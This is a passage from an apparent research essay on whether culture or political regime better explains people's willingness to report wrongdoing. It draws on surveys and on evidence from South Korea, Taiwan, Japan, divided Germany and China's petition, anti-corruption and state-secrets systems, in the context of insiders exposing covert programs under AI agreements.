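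Some of the other results look like a fault in the questionnaire. Officials who believed that men should work and women should stay at home were more willing to report both internally and externally, but also more likely to say they would stay silent. Park and colleagues suggest that such people might keep quiet at first and act later. A simpler explanation is that some respondents agreed with whatever statement they read. This is less likely to explain the result for horizontal collectivism, because horizontal collectivists were no more likely than others to say they would stay silent.

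The conditions of the survey may also have affected the answers. Heads of department approved the survey, and the researchers' assistants handed out the questionnaires at work and collected them as soon as people had finished. The forms were anonymous, but an official might still have hesitated to write that he would go to the newspapers. Even the full models, which also included fear, attitudes and length of service, explained only 11 to 20 per cent of the variation in officials' answers.

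### Deference to superiors

Power distance has less support than collectivism as an explanation. According to Nicholls and colleagues, an earlier study found that Americans and Canadians were less likely to report more powerful people, but the wrongdoer's power made no difference to Mexicans. Hofstede gave Mexico a power distance score of 81, about twice those of the United States and Canada, so power distance would predict the opposite. Clark and colleagues found that the wrongdoer's position influenced Americans, Chinese and Taiwanese more than Russians, although Russia has one of the highest power distance scores.

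If people expect a report to fail no matter who the wrongdoer is, they have little reason to treat managers and clerks differently, which might explain the Russian and Mexican results. Americans may distinguish between the two because they think a complaint about a clerk will succeed, while a senior manager can retaliate. If so, the studies measure how dangerous and useful people think reporting is more than how much they respect rank.

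### Internal, external and anonymous channels

Culture might also affect which channel people prefer. In 2006, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues tested this with 759 social science students: 284 in South Korea, 230 in Turkey and 245 in Britain (*Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, 2008). The students read about a man who discovers by chance that his company's sales department has evaded tax by falsifying its books and receipts. They rated several ways of reporting it from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve).

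| How the man reports it | South Korea | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Externally | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Anonymously | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Under his own name | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Through formal procedures | 3.64 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Informally, to someone he trusts | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Students in all three countries preferred internal reports to external ones. The preference was strongest in Britain, the most individualist of the three by Hofstede's scores, and British students approved least of reporting to outsiders. This counts against the idea that group loyalty keeps reports inside an organisation. British students may have had more confidence in a company's procedures.

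Anonymity mattered far more to students in South Korea, who rated anonymous reports 0.57 points above named ones, than to those in Britain, where the gap was 0.12, or Turkey, where it was 0.04. A survey limited to named reports would therefore understate South Koreans' support for reporting, as would an inspectorate that followed Rotblat's advice to disregard anonymous reports.

Park and colleagues also found that nationality mattered more than each student's cultural orientation, which they had expected to explain the differences between countries. Horizontal collectivists were more favourable than other students to external reporting in South Korea but less favourable in Turkey. Horizontal and vertical forms of individualism and collectivism together explained about 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes to external reporting in each of those countries, and none in Britain.

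Laws, economies and job markets may account for some of the differences between countries that culture does not explain. Japanese executives, for example, typically spend their whole careers at one company, so they cannot risk being fired for reporting wrongdoing. Their silence could look like group loyalty even if they felt none.

Evidence on channels in China and India is thinner. The Chinese participants in *Whistle-blowing & peer reporting* were readier to report a peer than to blow the whistle, but this comparison mainly concerns whom they would report, not which channel they would use. Brody, Gupta and Turner (2020), in *The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture on whistleblowing*, gave 432 accounting students in India and the United States a case about wrongdoing by their immediate supervisor. The students said how responsible they felt towards people at three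 levels of the company. Both their country and their own cultural values influenced whom they would report to. The experiment shows that culture can change the level of a company at which people report wrongdoing, but all three options were internal, so it does not cover reports to a regulator or a foreign inspector.

### Protection and rewards in the United States and Germany

Most proposals for AI agreements rely on legal protection and money to encourage insiders to report. *Is a Uniform Approach to Whistle-Blowing Regulation Effective* tested both incentives on 98 American and 84 German accountants. Participants took the role of an internal auditor who finds that a colleague has significantly overstated the company's income and assets. They rated how likely the auditor was to report the colleague, internally and externally, if only the investigator knew the auditor's identity, if everyone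 knew it, and if nobody did. The four versions of the case offered the auditor protection from retaliation, a reward, both or neither.

Protection and rewards encouraged the Americans to report but were less effective with the Germans. Both groups thought Martin's conduct about equally wrong and harmful, so German tolerance of fraud does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to Germany's historical fear and distrust of informers. But they acknowledge that they tested American rules and national attitudes together, because each country's laws and attitudes had developed side by side over decades.

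Other explanations are possible. With neither protection nor a reward, the Germans already averaged 5.24 out of 7 for internal reporting, which left less room for an incentive to raise it. Dividing 182 people between two countries and four versions also left only about 20 to 25 in each group, so the estimates are imprecise.

Rewards did not make even the Americans more willing to report externally. The researchers suggest that people may doubt they will be paid. American regulators had paid only 22 whistleblowers in the first few years of a reward program started in 2011, although 120 people claimed awards in 2015 alone. Payment can also weaken the feeling that reporting is a moral duty. A reward in an AI agreement might have the same problems, particularly if a rival government paid it, since colleagues could then call the whistleblower a paid agent.

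### What employees did

In all these studies, people said what they or someone else would or should do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared such answers with what people said they had done. In 2017 he surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies with at least 100 staff, split roughly equally between China, Germany and Russia. He asked whether they had ever suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

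To compare the groups, Oelrich counted each actual report as 5 and each decision to stay silent as 1. The 233 people who had faced a real case averaged 2.70, which means that about 42 per cent of them had reported it:

(2.70 − 1) / 4 = 0.425

Those who imagined a case averaged 3.35, which would correspond to 59 per cent if 1 meant no chance and 5 meant certainty. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did is much smaller than among the Amsterdam students. But Oelrich asked only about people's current companies, so he missed anyone who had reported a crime and then lost their job or resigned. Some respondents may also have claimed reports they never made.

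Country made no significant difference to whether people had reported a real case. In imagined cases, Russians were less willing than Germans to report, but Chinese employees did not differ significantly from Germans. This counts against a large cultural effect, since Hofstede's scores for China and Germany are far apart, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one. The analysis included only 215 real cases. If these were evenly divided between the countries, it could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points between two of them. Oelrich also adjusted for fear of retaliation. If culture affects reporting partly by making people afraid, this adjustment would have removed some of culture's effect.

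Company rules had a clearer effect. Oelrich counted measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training, and a likely penalty for taking a bribe. In the real cases, each additional measure was associated with about 15 percentage points more reporting. About half of the German respondents knew of a compliance officer and a code of conduct at their company, compared with about a quarter in China and Russia. Researchers who ignored these measures might attribute their effects to culture. The measures did not make people less afraid of retaliation, however, so guidance on how to report may work better than assurances of safety.

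Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale reduced actual reporting by about 8 percentage points, but reduced stated willingness to report by the equivalent of only 2. If that is right, surveys overstate willingness most in the countries where reporting is most dangerous. However, the size of the difference is doubtful. Answers about real cases could only be yes or no, while answers about imagined cases could fall anywhere in between, which makes the same effect look larger in the real cases. When Oelrich kept only the answers at the two extremes for imagined cases and analysed both groups as yes-or-no choices, fear had a similar effect in each.

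He had no data on prison or the punishment of relatives, because his respondents were thinking about their jobs, how their identity would be handled, and whether anyone would investigate.

### Students, translated questions and national averages

Data on conduct like Oelrich's are rare. Of the 217 studies in the review by Nicholls and colleagues, only 30 concerned past events, while 117 used invented scenarios and 70 asked for general views. Many of the cross-national comparisons used students because researchers can find similar groups of them in each country. But most students have no career or family income to lose, and few have spent years building the loyalties that supposedly keep employees quiet. Student samples could therefore understate the effects of both culture and fear.

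Translation is another source of error. Two countries' averages are comparable only if the questions measure the same attitude in both languages, a condition called measurement invariance. Statisticians check whether answers to the questions vary together in the same pattern in each country. *A Test of the Multidimensionality of the Self-Construal Scale* (2012) applied such a check to a questionnaire on how far people see themselves as independent of others or connected to them. The American answers showed the expected pattern, but in Thailand five of the questions were unrelated to any of the attitudes they should have measured.

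Trongmateerut and Sweeney tested their questions for invariance before comparing Thais with Americans, which makes their contrary result harder to dismiss. Park and colleagues had to discard 14 of their 24 questions on students' cultural orientation, leaving only two or three for each type. Poor measurement may therefore partly explain the weak effects of orientation in their study.

Other researchers applied Hofstede's national averages to individuals. Brody and colleagues criticise this practice, citing an analysis of almost 600 studies that warned against ignoring differences within countries. The three-country survey of students shows that it can mislead. British students scored 3.64 on horizontal collectivism, almost the same as the South Koreans' 3.73. The South Koreans were also the most competitive of the three groups, scoring 3.68 on vertical individualism compared with 2.97 in Britain.

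### When the wrongdoer is a state

The wrongdoers in these studies are nearly always companies or their employees, and reporting their crimes to the authorities helps the state, as an officially permitted complaint does. Even in surveys of government staff, the reports are usually lawful. For example, Chang, Wilding and Shin, in *Determinants of whistleblowing intention*, surveyed 5,706 South Korean central government officials who worked under laws that had given whistleblowers immunity and even financial rewards.

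An engineer who considered exposing a covert AI program would have to weigh loyalty to her country as well as to her employer. Loyalty might lead Thai accountants to expose a dishonest manager to save their company, but it would discourage reporting the secret program, because many people would see the program as helping their country and the report as harming it. National loyalty could discourage reporting in an individualist country too, because people who feel little attachment to an employer may still be patriotic. It could also help an agreement if insiders came to believe that the secret program endangered their country.

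People's reasons for obeying rules might matter in a similar way. *We Are Not Like Them. They Are Not Like Us* compared moral reasoning in Thailand and the United States. Thais mostly reasoned in ways that upheld the existing order, while Americans were divided between self-interest and abstract ideals. A wish to uphold the existing order, like the respect for law that Americans expressed in the 1958 poll, would give people a reason to expose a secret program only if the law required it.

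## Separating culture from regime type: East Asia and divided Germany

China and the United States differ in both culture and regime, so a gap between them in willingness to report wrongdoing cannot show which difference explains it. Suppose 60 per cent of Americans would report a corrupt official and 30 per cent of people in China would. Either culture or fear of the state could account for the whole gap, and a larger survey would only measure it more precisely.

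A third society that resembled China in culture and the United States in regime would help separate the two. If 45 per cent of people there would report the official, 15 of the 30 points would be attributed to regime and 15 to culture. (All these figures are invented.) This split assumes that a closed regime has the same effect in every culture, which nobody has established. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are the obvious candidates. On Hofstede's original individualism index, Taiwan (17) and South Korea scored slightly below China, though Japan scored 46. South Korea gained free presidential elections in 1987. Taiwan lifted martial law that year and first elected its president directly in 1996. Japan has been a democracy since the American occupation after the Second World War.

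### South Korea before and after 1987

Some South Koreans exposed government wrongdoing even under dictatorship. In January 1987 police in Seoul tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death, and the authorities arrested two officers. A prison official told Lee Bu-young, a journalist held in the same jail as the two officers, that three more had taken part. A guard smuggled out Lee's notes, and in May Catholic priests made the cover-up public. The disclosure helped start the protests that won free elections.

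Within three years of those elections, insiders were going to the public more directly. In 1990 Lee Moon-ok, a government auditor, told the *Hankyoreh*, a newspaper founded two years earlier, that his superiors had stopped an inquiry into large companies' property holdings. Prosecutors had him arrested, but the Supreme Court acquitted him in 1996. Later in 1990 a conscript, Yoon Seok-yang, walked out of the military's security command with records of its surveillance of about 1,300 civilians. The defence minister lost his job, and Yoon later went to prison for desertion.

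Neither man had a whistleblower law to protect him, since South Korea did not pass one until 2001. But by then a newspaper would print such a story, and a court might acquit the person who told it. Culture can hardly have changed much in three years. Still, a few cases cannot show how often people reported wrongdoing, and a dictatorship would have hidden many failed reports.

The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a South Korean government agency, now protects and rewards people who report corruption or threats to the public, such as unsafe food or pollution. Reports of threats to the public led to 224.2 billion won in fines and penalties in 2019, according to Asia Economy's *202,000 Public Interest Reports in 2019 Confirmed Suspicions*. That is about 1.1 million won (less than $1,000) for each of the 202,000 reports, so most of them probably concerned small offences. Anyone can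 make such a report, and many must have come from customers and passers-by. The number of reports also depends on what the law covers. The number of laws whose violation people could report was due to rise from 284 to 467 in November 2020, so a higher count after that would not show that South Koreans had become braver.

The commission rewards far fewer people. The table combines figures from Asia Economy's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 1.5 Billion KRW in Compensation*, a later Asia Economy report, and Financial News' *How much can you get for public interest reporting?* (2025).

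| Quarter | People rewarded | Rewards (won) | Public money recovered (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 74 | 1.54 billion | 56.8 billion |
| January–March 2025 | 59 | 0.63 billion | 7.25 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 44 | 0.65 billion | 6.5 billion |

The average reward over the three quarters was about 16 million won, or roughly $11,000. Moon reported in *Anti-Corruption Commission* that in 2020 the commission had paid 5 billion won by late November and public bodies had recovered 68 billion. Much of the recovered money had been paid out on false claims for medical, welfare, employment and research funds. The state approves of such complaints because it wants its money back. The figures are evidence against the view, held by some critics of the 2001 law, that it suited only individualist societies. They cannot show that employees have become more willing to accuse their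 superiors, because there are no comparable figures from the dictatorship.

### Taiwan's delayed protection

Long before Taiwan became a democracy, its government encouraged citizens to inform on communist spies, but it gave officials no such encouragement to expose wrongdoing by the government itself. Under a 1950 statute, people who knew of a spy and kept quiet faced one to seven years in prison, and an informant could receive 30 per cent of the spy's confiscated property.

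That changed slowly under democracy. In 2019 the cabinet approved a draft law covering both public and private employees, though Focus Taiwan reported that activists feared it would discourage people from going to the media. The legislature eventually chose a narrower version from the Kuomintang party, which Liberty Times described as limited to government agencies and state-owned businesses. The *Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act* (Ministry of Justice, 2025) took effect on 22 July 2025 (Administrative Enforcement Agency, 2025), six months after its promulgation and 29 years after Taiwan began electing its presidents directly. Any earlier comparison with China therefore tested the effect of democracy without a general whistleblower law.

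The act protects and rewards people who report through the channels it specifies. If an employer punishes someone who made a signed report to a listed agency, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can prove it would have done the same anyway. A civil servant who deliberately leaks the person's identity faces up to five years in prison. Rewards are at least 10 per cent of the resulting fines and recovered assets, though not for officials who learned of the offence while exercising public authority.

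A whistleblower who goes to the press has full protection if the agency has failed to respond within 20 days and again within 10 days of a reminder. Someone who goes to the press first is protected only if an investigation confirms the report. Whistleblowers may report information classified as secret or top secret only to senior prosecutors' offices. The list of bodies that can receive protected reports includes no foreign ones, so an official who told international inspectors about a secret state program could still face prosecution. The act does not cover an engineer at a private chip company with no government contract.

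### Japan's changing law

Japan remained a democracy while its whistleblower law changed, so a change of regime cannot explain any rise in reporting there. Critics called the original 2004 act "toothless", as Amato (2020) notes in *Key Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act Require Stronger Compliance*. Since June 2022, an amendment has required companies with more than 300 regular workers to run a system for handling reports.

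An expert panel assessed the results in the Consumer Affairs Agency's 2024 report on the whistleblower protection system (*公益通報者保護制度検討会報告書*). Between 2016 and 2023, the share of companies with an internal reporting system rose from 82 to 91.5 per cent among those with more than 300 workers, and from 26.3 to 46.9 per cent among smaller ones. Most companies with over 3,000 staff received 30 or fewer reports a year in 2016, and more than 30 in 2023. Companies with good systems were probably more likely to answer the survey, which would inflate these figures. Even so, 30 per cent of the companies with a system had received no reports in a year.

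The agency also questioned 10,000 workers. Of those who knew the internal reporting system well, 53.7 per cent said they would report a serious violation at work, and 18.3 per cent had reported some breach of the law or company rules. Among those who did not know the system, the shares were 9.2 and 1.8 per cent. The 44.5-point gap in willingness within one country is wider than the 33-point gap between Japan and Britain in the 1958 treaty poll. Training cannot explain all of this gap, because people who have reported something will have learned how the system works.

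The low figure of 9.2 per cent also leaves out people who said that they would "probably" report. The Cabinet Office's *公益通報者保護制度に関する実態について（概要）* (2011) summarises an October 2010 survey in which only 10.4 per cent of workers said outright that they would report, but another 45.8 per cent said that they would in principle. Nearly two-thirds of the workers surveyed did not know that the act existed. Many Japanese workers were apparently hesitant about reporting rather than opposed to it, at a time when most had not heard of any protection.

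A stronger amendment to Japan's whistleblower law takes effect on 1 December 2026, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *公益通報者保護法の改正について（協力依頼）* (2025) and Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). Under the new text, translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), courts will presume that a dismissal or disciplinary punishment within a year of a report was retaliation. Managers who retaliate in these ways can go to prison for up to six months, and their company can be fined up to 30 million yen, about $200,000. Employers may not try to identify a whistleblower without good reason. South Korea already penalized retaliation and shifted the burden of proof in a similar way, so the two countries' laws differed for years despite their supposedly similar cultures.

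People who report their own government get less protection. The presumption of retaliation does not cover public employees or members of the armed forces, and the fine for companies does not apply to the state. A reportable fact must also involve one of about 500 listed laws, on matters such as safety, consumer protection and competition. A treaty violation would qualify only if one of those laws penalised it. The expert panel generally considered that officials who report crimes do not break their duty of secrecy, but it also recorded the opinion that some national security information might have to stay secret even then.

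### Ostracism in democracies

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that people in these democracies still shun those who report. Hiroaki Kushioka told a Japanese newspaper in 1974 that his employer, the haulage company Tonami, belonged to an illegal price cartel. For about thirty years, the company kept him in a small room at a training centre, gave him menial work and did not promote him. Masaharu Hamada, a salesman at the camera maker Olympus, used its internal hotline in 2007. The staff who ran it revealed his name to his managers, who moved him to a job in which he had no experience. In South Korea, Kim Yong-chul, once Samsung's chief lawyer, accused the company of bribery in 2007. Many people called him a traitor, and leading newspapers refused to advertise his book about it.

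Officials who report wrongdoing fare no better. In 2024 a senior official in Hyogo prefecture anonymously accused its governor, Motohiko Saito, of misconduct. The prefecture tracked him down and suspended him, and he died that July. An independent committee later concluded that the search for him had been illegal, but by then voters had re-elected the governor. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) lists this among the cases that drew attention to Japan's whistleblower law. In 2025 South Korea's commission was still prioritizing better protection and larger relief payments, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *ACRC Announced Its 2025 Achievements in Commemoration of International Anti-Corruption Day* (2025). These priorities suggest that people there still suffer for reporting.

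These cases show that democracy does not end ostracism, but they would support the cultural explanation only if ostracism were worse in East Asia than elsewhere. Joseph Darby, the American soldier who gave investigators photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in 2004, met such hostility in his home town in Maryland that he did not return to live there.

Employment practices also explain some of the Japanese cases. Large Japanese companies typically hire people without a fixed job or location and transfer them freely, so a manager can send someone to an unwanted post without dismissing him. Because employers feared losing this freedom, the new criminal penalties and the presumption of retaliation do not cover ordinary transfers or harassment. A worker treated as Tonami treated Kushioka would still have to prove the company's motive. In the agency's survey, 62.6 per cent of those who would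 report to their employer wanted to do so anonymously, and 57.4 per cent of these feared consequences such as an unwelcome transfer. Japanese employment law gives them reason to be cautious, regardless of how they feel about loyalty.

### What the Stasi left behind

Germany allows the reverse comparison, because Germans shared a national culture before 1945 and then lived under opposed regimes until 1990. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 180,000 informers in a population of 16 million. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether the places with the most informers still differed from others after reunification.

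The Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people already distrusted the state, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a border between Stasi districts. The districts recruited informers at different rates, but people who lived a few miles apart should otherwise have been much alike. The researchers combined this comparison with an instrumental variable, which affected the number of informers but should have affected trust only through that number.

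Lichter and colleagues found that denser spying caused lasting distrust of both other people and institutions, as well as lower incomes and a higher risk of unemployment. In a 2016 version, they also reported less social activity. These results are better evidence of cause than a comparison of eastern with western Germany, which differed in much besides surveillance. But the study measured trust, and its bearing on reporting wrongdoing is less certain. People who distrust institutions may think a report is useless or dangerous, while people who distrust their colleagues may feel less need to protect them.

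The German evidence also shows why culture and regime are hard to separate. Someone who polled eastern Germans in 2000 might have attributed their distrust to culture, although the Stasi had caused part of it. South Korea and Taiwan also spent decades under dictatorship, and some of the remaining reluctance to report wrongdoing there may date from those years. If so, comparing them with China understates the effect of the regime. In the invented example, if martial law caused 5 of the 15 points between Taiwan and the United States, regime would account for 20 of the 30 points and culture for 10.

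If so, reluctance to report that comes from a regime is not permanent, but it may take a generation to fade after the penalties end. A covert program that violates an AI agreement could finish long before then.

### Evidence that could decide the question

On current evidence, regime and law seem to explain how much people report better than culture does. South Korean insiders went to the press soon after free elections, and large Japanese companies received more reports after the law changed. Culture seems to better explain how people report and what they weigh when deciding. Personal ties influenced both Chinese and Taiwanese respondents in the survey by Clark and colleagues, despite their different regimes, and South Korean students were unusually keen on anonymity. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between China and the United States is due to culture and how much to regime and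 law.

Japanese law requires companies with more than 300 regular workers to run a reporting system, while smaller companies only have to try to. Researchers could easily isolate the law's effect by comparing companies just above and just below this threshold, since their staff share a culture and a government.

To separate culture from regime, researchers could give the same questionnaire to people in mainland China, mainland emigrants and Taiwanese. The explanations predict different results:

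| Main cause of reluctance | Mainland residents | Mainland emigrants | Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fear of the state | Low willingness | Close to Taiwanese | Higher |
| Habits learned under the regime | Low | Low if they left as adults | Higher |
| Shared culture | Low | Low | Low |

Emigrants to Western countries could also pick up Western attitudes, which would make culture look weaker than it is. Studying the more than 300,000 mainlanders who have married and settled in Taiwan would avoid much of that problem. Most of them are women, so researchers would have to compare them with Taiwanese and mainland women. Researchers would also have to ask who still has close relatives in China, because people can remain afraid after emigrating. With direct questions, about 400 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, but the list experiment for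 mainland residents would have to be much larger.

The questionnaire would also need a case about a secret state program, because Taiwanese people might be much more willing than mainlanders to report a corrupt official but just as unwilling to tell foreigners about a weapons laboratory.

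## China: complaints the state invites and disclosures it punishes

Chinese people complain to the authorities in very large numbers, and official counts record what they did, which polls cannot. But nearly all of these are complaints the state invites. People who take other information to the public or to foreigners can go to prison.

### Petitions and the journey to Beijing

The broadest channel is the petition system, *xinfang* ("letters and visits"). Governments at every level have petition offices, where anyone can complain about unpaid wages, a demolished house or a dishonest official. Staff rarely investigate. Under regulations that the Party and the central government issued together in 2022, they register a complaint and pass it to the body responsible, which should normally decide within 60 days. A dissatisfied petitioner can ask higher levels for two reviews, after which the authorities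 stop accepting the same complaint. Officials must not retaliate or show an accusation to the accused.

The regulations make local governments responsible for local problems, so a complaint often ends up close to the people who caused the problem. Petition offices have some power over bodies that ignore complaints, but they may not use it often. The petition office of Xinyang, a city of about six million people in Henan province, reported that in 2025 it formally criticised such bodies four times and referred two matters for disciplinary action (信阳市信访局, 2026).

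Petitioners who come in person are supposed to go no more than one level above the responsible body, but many have gone straight to Beijing. Until 2013, the national petition office ranked provinces by how many irregular petitioners came from each, so local officials had a strong reason to stop them. For *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009), Human Rights Watch interviewed 38 people whom local officials or their hired guards had seized and held in secret "black jails". In 2012 police in Hunan province sent Tang Hui to a labour camp after she petitioned for heavier sentences for the men who had raped her 11-year-old daughter and forced her into prostitution. Public anger led to her release within days, and China abolished that type of labour camp the following year.

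The sociologist Yu Jianrong surveyed 632 petitioners in Beijing in 2004 and found that about two in a thousand had succeeded. This figure exaggerates how often petitions fail, because people whose local officials had helped them had no reason to go to Beijing.

The pressure to keep petitioners quiet has continued since the rankings ended. The *2025年法治政府建设年度情況報告* of 北京市东城区信访办公室, the petitions office of a district in central Beijing, describes stability during major events as a primary political task. Staff carry it out partly by looking for disputes in advance and containing them at source. The office also claims that it accepted and completed every petition on time, but these figures measure only speed, and an office could achieve them even if it rejected every complaint.

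### Accusing officials

People report corruption to the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's disciplinary body, or to its local branches. These bodies share staff with the state's supervisory commissions and take reports by letter, in person, and through the 12388 telephone line and website. Under rules from 2020, people who give their names should hear within 15 working days whether the commission has accepted their report, and later what it found. Staff may not check the handwriting or internet address of an anonymous report without permission. An official who retaliates against someone for reporting can go to prison for up to seven years, and anyone who deliberately makes a false accusation can go to prison for up to ten.

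The table combines the commission's national totals from 孙 (2026), 宋 (2025, *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次*), and 董 and 孙 (2026, *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部*).

| | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions and reports received | 4,168,000 | 3,144,000 | 3,506,000 |
| Accusations among them | 1,282,000 | 996,000 | 847,000 |
| Leads handled | 2,630,000 | 1,976,000 | 2,149,000 |
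| Cases opened | 1,012,000 | 789,000 | 800,000 |
| People punished | 983,000 | 677,000 | 680,000 |
| Punished at provincial or ministerial rank or above | 69 | 41 | 105 |

Fewer than a third of the messages are accusations. The 2025 total of accusations is less remarkable when adjusted for population, at about nine for every 10,000 people. South Koreans made about 39 public interest reports for every 10,000 people in 2019, although many concerned matters such as unsafe food, which people in China would report elsewhere.

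In the first nine months of 2026, accusations fell 15 per cent from a year earlier, but the commissions opened slightly more cases. Inspections, audits and other investigations also produce leads, so the number of punishments depends heavily on how hard the leadership pushes for enforcement. Semafor's *China ramps up push for party discipline* (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the punishments suggest Xi wants more commitment to his agenda. Most of those punished are minor figures. About 467,000 of the 680,000 punished in that period were in the category for villages, companies and others outside the official ranks.

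The commission can act on a report in ways that a weak regulator cannot. It detained 47,000 people in 2025, according to China Daily, and it can hold them for months without a lawyer. Discipline bodies also received about 15,500 leads or complaints about their own staff in the first half of 2026 and opened cases against 1,685 staff members, as 新京报's *全国纪检监察机关上半年接收涉纪检监察干部问题线索或反映1.55万余件次* (2026) reports.

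The Party's leaders use this power over the people below them. Li Xi, who runs the commission, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Party. An engineer who reported a secret program that the leadership had approved would therefore be complaining to the people who approved it.

### Paying people to report companies and spies

The Chinese state also pays employees to expose their employers. Under rules from 2018, people who report serious workplace safety hazards to the emergency management authorities can receive 15 per cent of the resulting fine, from 3,000 to 300,000 yuan (about $450 to $45,000). Later rules provide for larger rewards for employees of the company. Market regulators, which handle problems such as unsafe food and fake medicines, can pay up to a million yuan and may also pay insiders more. These schemes resemble the American program that pays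 people who report financial fraud, so the state evidently does not regard insider reporting as foreign to Chinese culture.

Everyday complaints go to city telephone lines. The ten main subjects in *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (北京市政务服务和数据管理局, 2026) include market regulation, labour and social security, traffic, housing and private training schools. People also report what others write online. According to *今年9月全国受理网络举报1740.5万件* (王, 2026), the authorities and websites received 17.4 million reports of illegal or harmful content in September 2026, about 93 per cent of which went to the large websites. The subjects included pornography, gambling and rumours, so some people may just have clicked a button to get rid of a nuisance.

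Reports about spies go to the Ministry of State Security, which opened its 12339 hotline in 2015. Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026) says the authorities have rewarded over 800 people since 2019 and that the highest payments exceed 100,000 yuan. Those rewarded include a taxi driver whose passenger was secretly photographing a sensitive site, fishermen who pulled surveillance devices out of the sea, and a student who reported someone selling state secrets. The ministry's article says the number of reports keeps rising but gives no total.

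The Counter-Espionage Law requires people to report espionage. If reporting puts them in danger, they can ask for protection for themselves and their close relatives. China has adopted much of what Szilard, Clark and Sohn wanted for arms control: a legal duty to report, cash rewards and protection for families. But it uses these measures to catch people who give information to foreigners.

### Hong Kong's tip line

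Hong Kong's police opened a similar channel, a tip line, in November 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city that June. They encouraged people to send information anonymously, Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported. The line received over 200,000 messages in its first year. The Hong Kong Police Force counted more than 1.1 million by the end of 2025, sent by text message, email and the Chinese messaging service WeChat. In April 2026 the city's security chief put the total at 1.2 million, according to TVB News' *Security Chief* (2026).

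That number is large for a city of 7.5 million people, but it is a count of messages, not people or offences. In the line's first week, a government source told Leung, a *South China Morning Post* reporter, that some messages were repeats. The newspaper's *Hong Kong national security law* reports that the police said they would not reply to messages, so senders could not know whether one was enough.

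The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* (2026) reports that 180 of those arrested had been convicted by early April. The line received roughly 3,000 messages for each arrest, but the figures do not show how many arrests began with a message. Even so, the line shows how quickly a government can attract reports once it asks for them. When it opened, opposition lawmakers warned that it would make people afraid to discuss politics. If they were right, it could also make an insider less likely to confide in a colleague before exposing government wrongdoing.

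### Who decides what is secret

China's State Secrets Law covers economic and social development, science and technology, as well as defence and diplomacy. Central and provincial bodies can classify information as top secret, highly secret or secret. City bodies can use only the lower two levels. The head of each body, or someone the head appoints, decides what to classify. In a criminal case, the state's secrecy authorities assess whether the information was secret, and a defendant has little chance of getting a court to overrule them.

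In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database about Chinese oil wells for his American employer. His supporters said the authorities had classified the data only after the purchase.

A revision that took effect in May 2024 added "work secrets" to the law, meaning matters that are not state secrets but could have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Almost any embarrassing document might fit that description. A public official who leaks one can lose his job, even if it doesn't threaten national security. The law also restricts foreign travel by people who handle state secrets.

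### Telling foreigners

Penalties depend heavily on who receives the information. Under Article 398 of the Criminal Law, an official who discloses state secrets can go to prison for up to three years, or up to seven in especially serious cases. Under Article 111, supplying secrets to any foreign organisation or person normally carries five to ten years, or ten years to life in especially serious cases. Courts can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave.

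Article 111 also covers "intelligence", which the Supreme People's Court defined in 2001 as unpublished matters that bear on national security and interests. An engineer could therefore break the law by giving a foreign inspector unclassified information. The article does not exempt people who expose a crime or a treaty violation.

The best-known recent sentences were for selling secrets. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a former assistant engineer at a research institute, identified only as Liu, had received a death sentence for selling classified material to foreign intelligence services. In 2016 state television reported a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold about 150,000 documents from an institute that worked on codes. These cases would frighten an engineer thinking of talking to a foreigner, but they do not show how a court would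 treat someone who disclosed secrets out of conscience and took no money.

Shi Tao's case is closer to insider reporting. In 2004 Shi, a journalist in Hunan, learned at work how the Party wanted newspapers to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square. He emailed a summary to a website in New York. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison under Article 111, although the information concerned censorship and he was not accused of selling it.

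Foreign governments are nevertheless inviting such disclosures. In June 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau opened a web page where people in China can offer political, military and economic information. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that the bureau had followed the example of American, British and Israeli intelligence services and had given users six safety instructions. The page offers people in China no legal protection, and giving information to a foreign intelligence service is the kind of disclosure most likely to look like espionage.

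### Jiang Yanyong and SARS

Doctors who warned about two epidemics ran into limits on what the state allows people to report. In early April 2003, China's health minister said that Beijing had had 12 cases of SARS, a new and often deadly lung disease, and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew from colleagues that a single military hospital in the city had about 60 patients and seven deaths. He wrote to a state television channel and a Hong Kong broadcaster, but neither used his letter. The American magazine *Time* obtained it and published his figures on 8 April.

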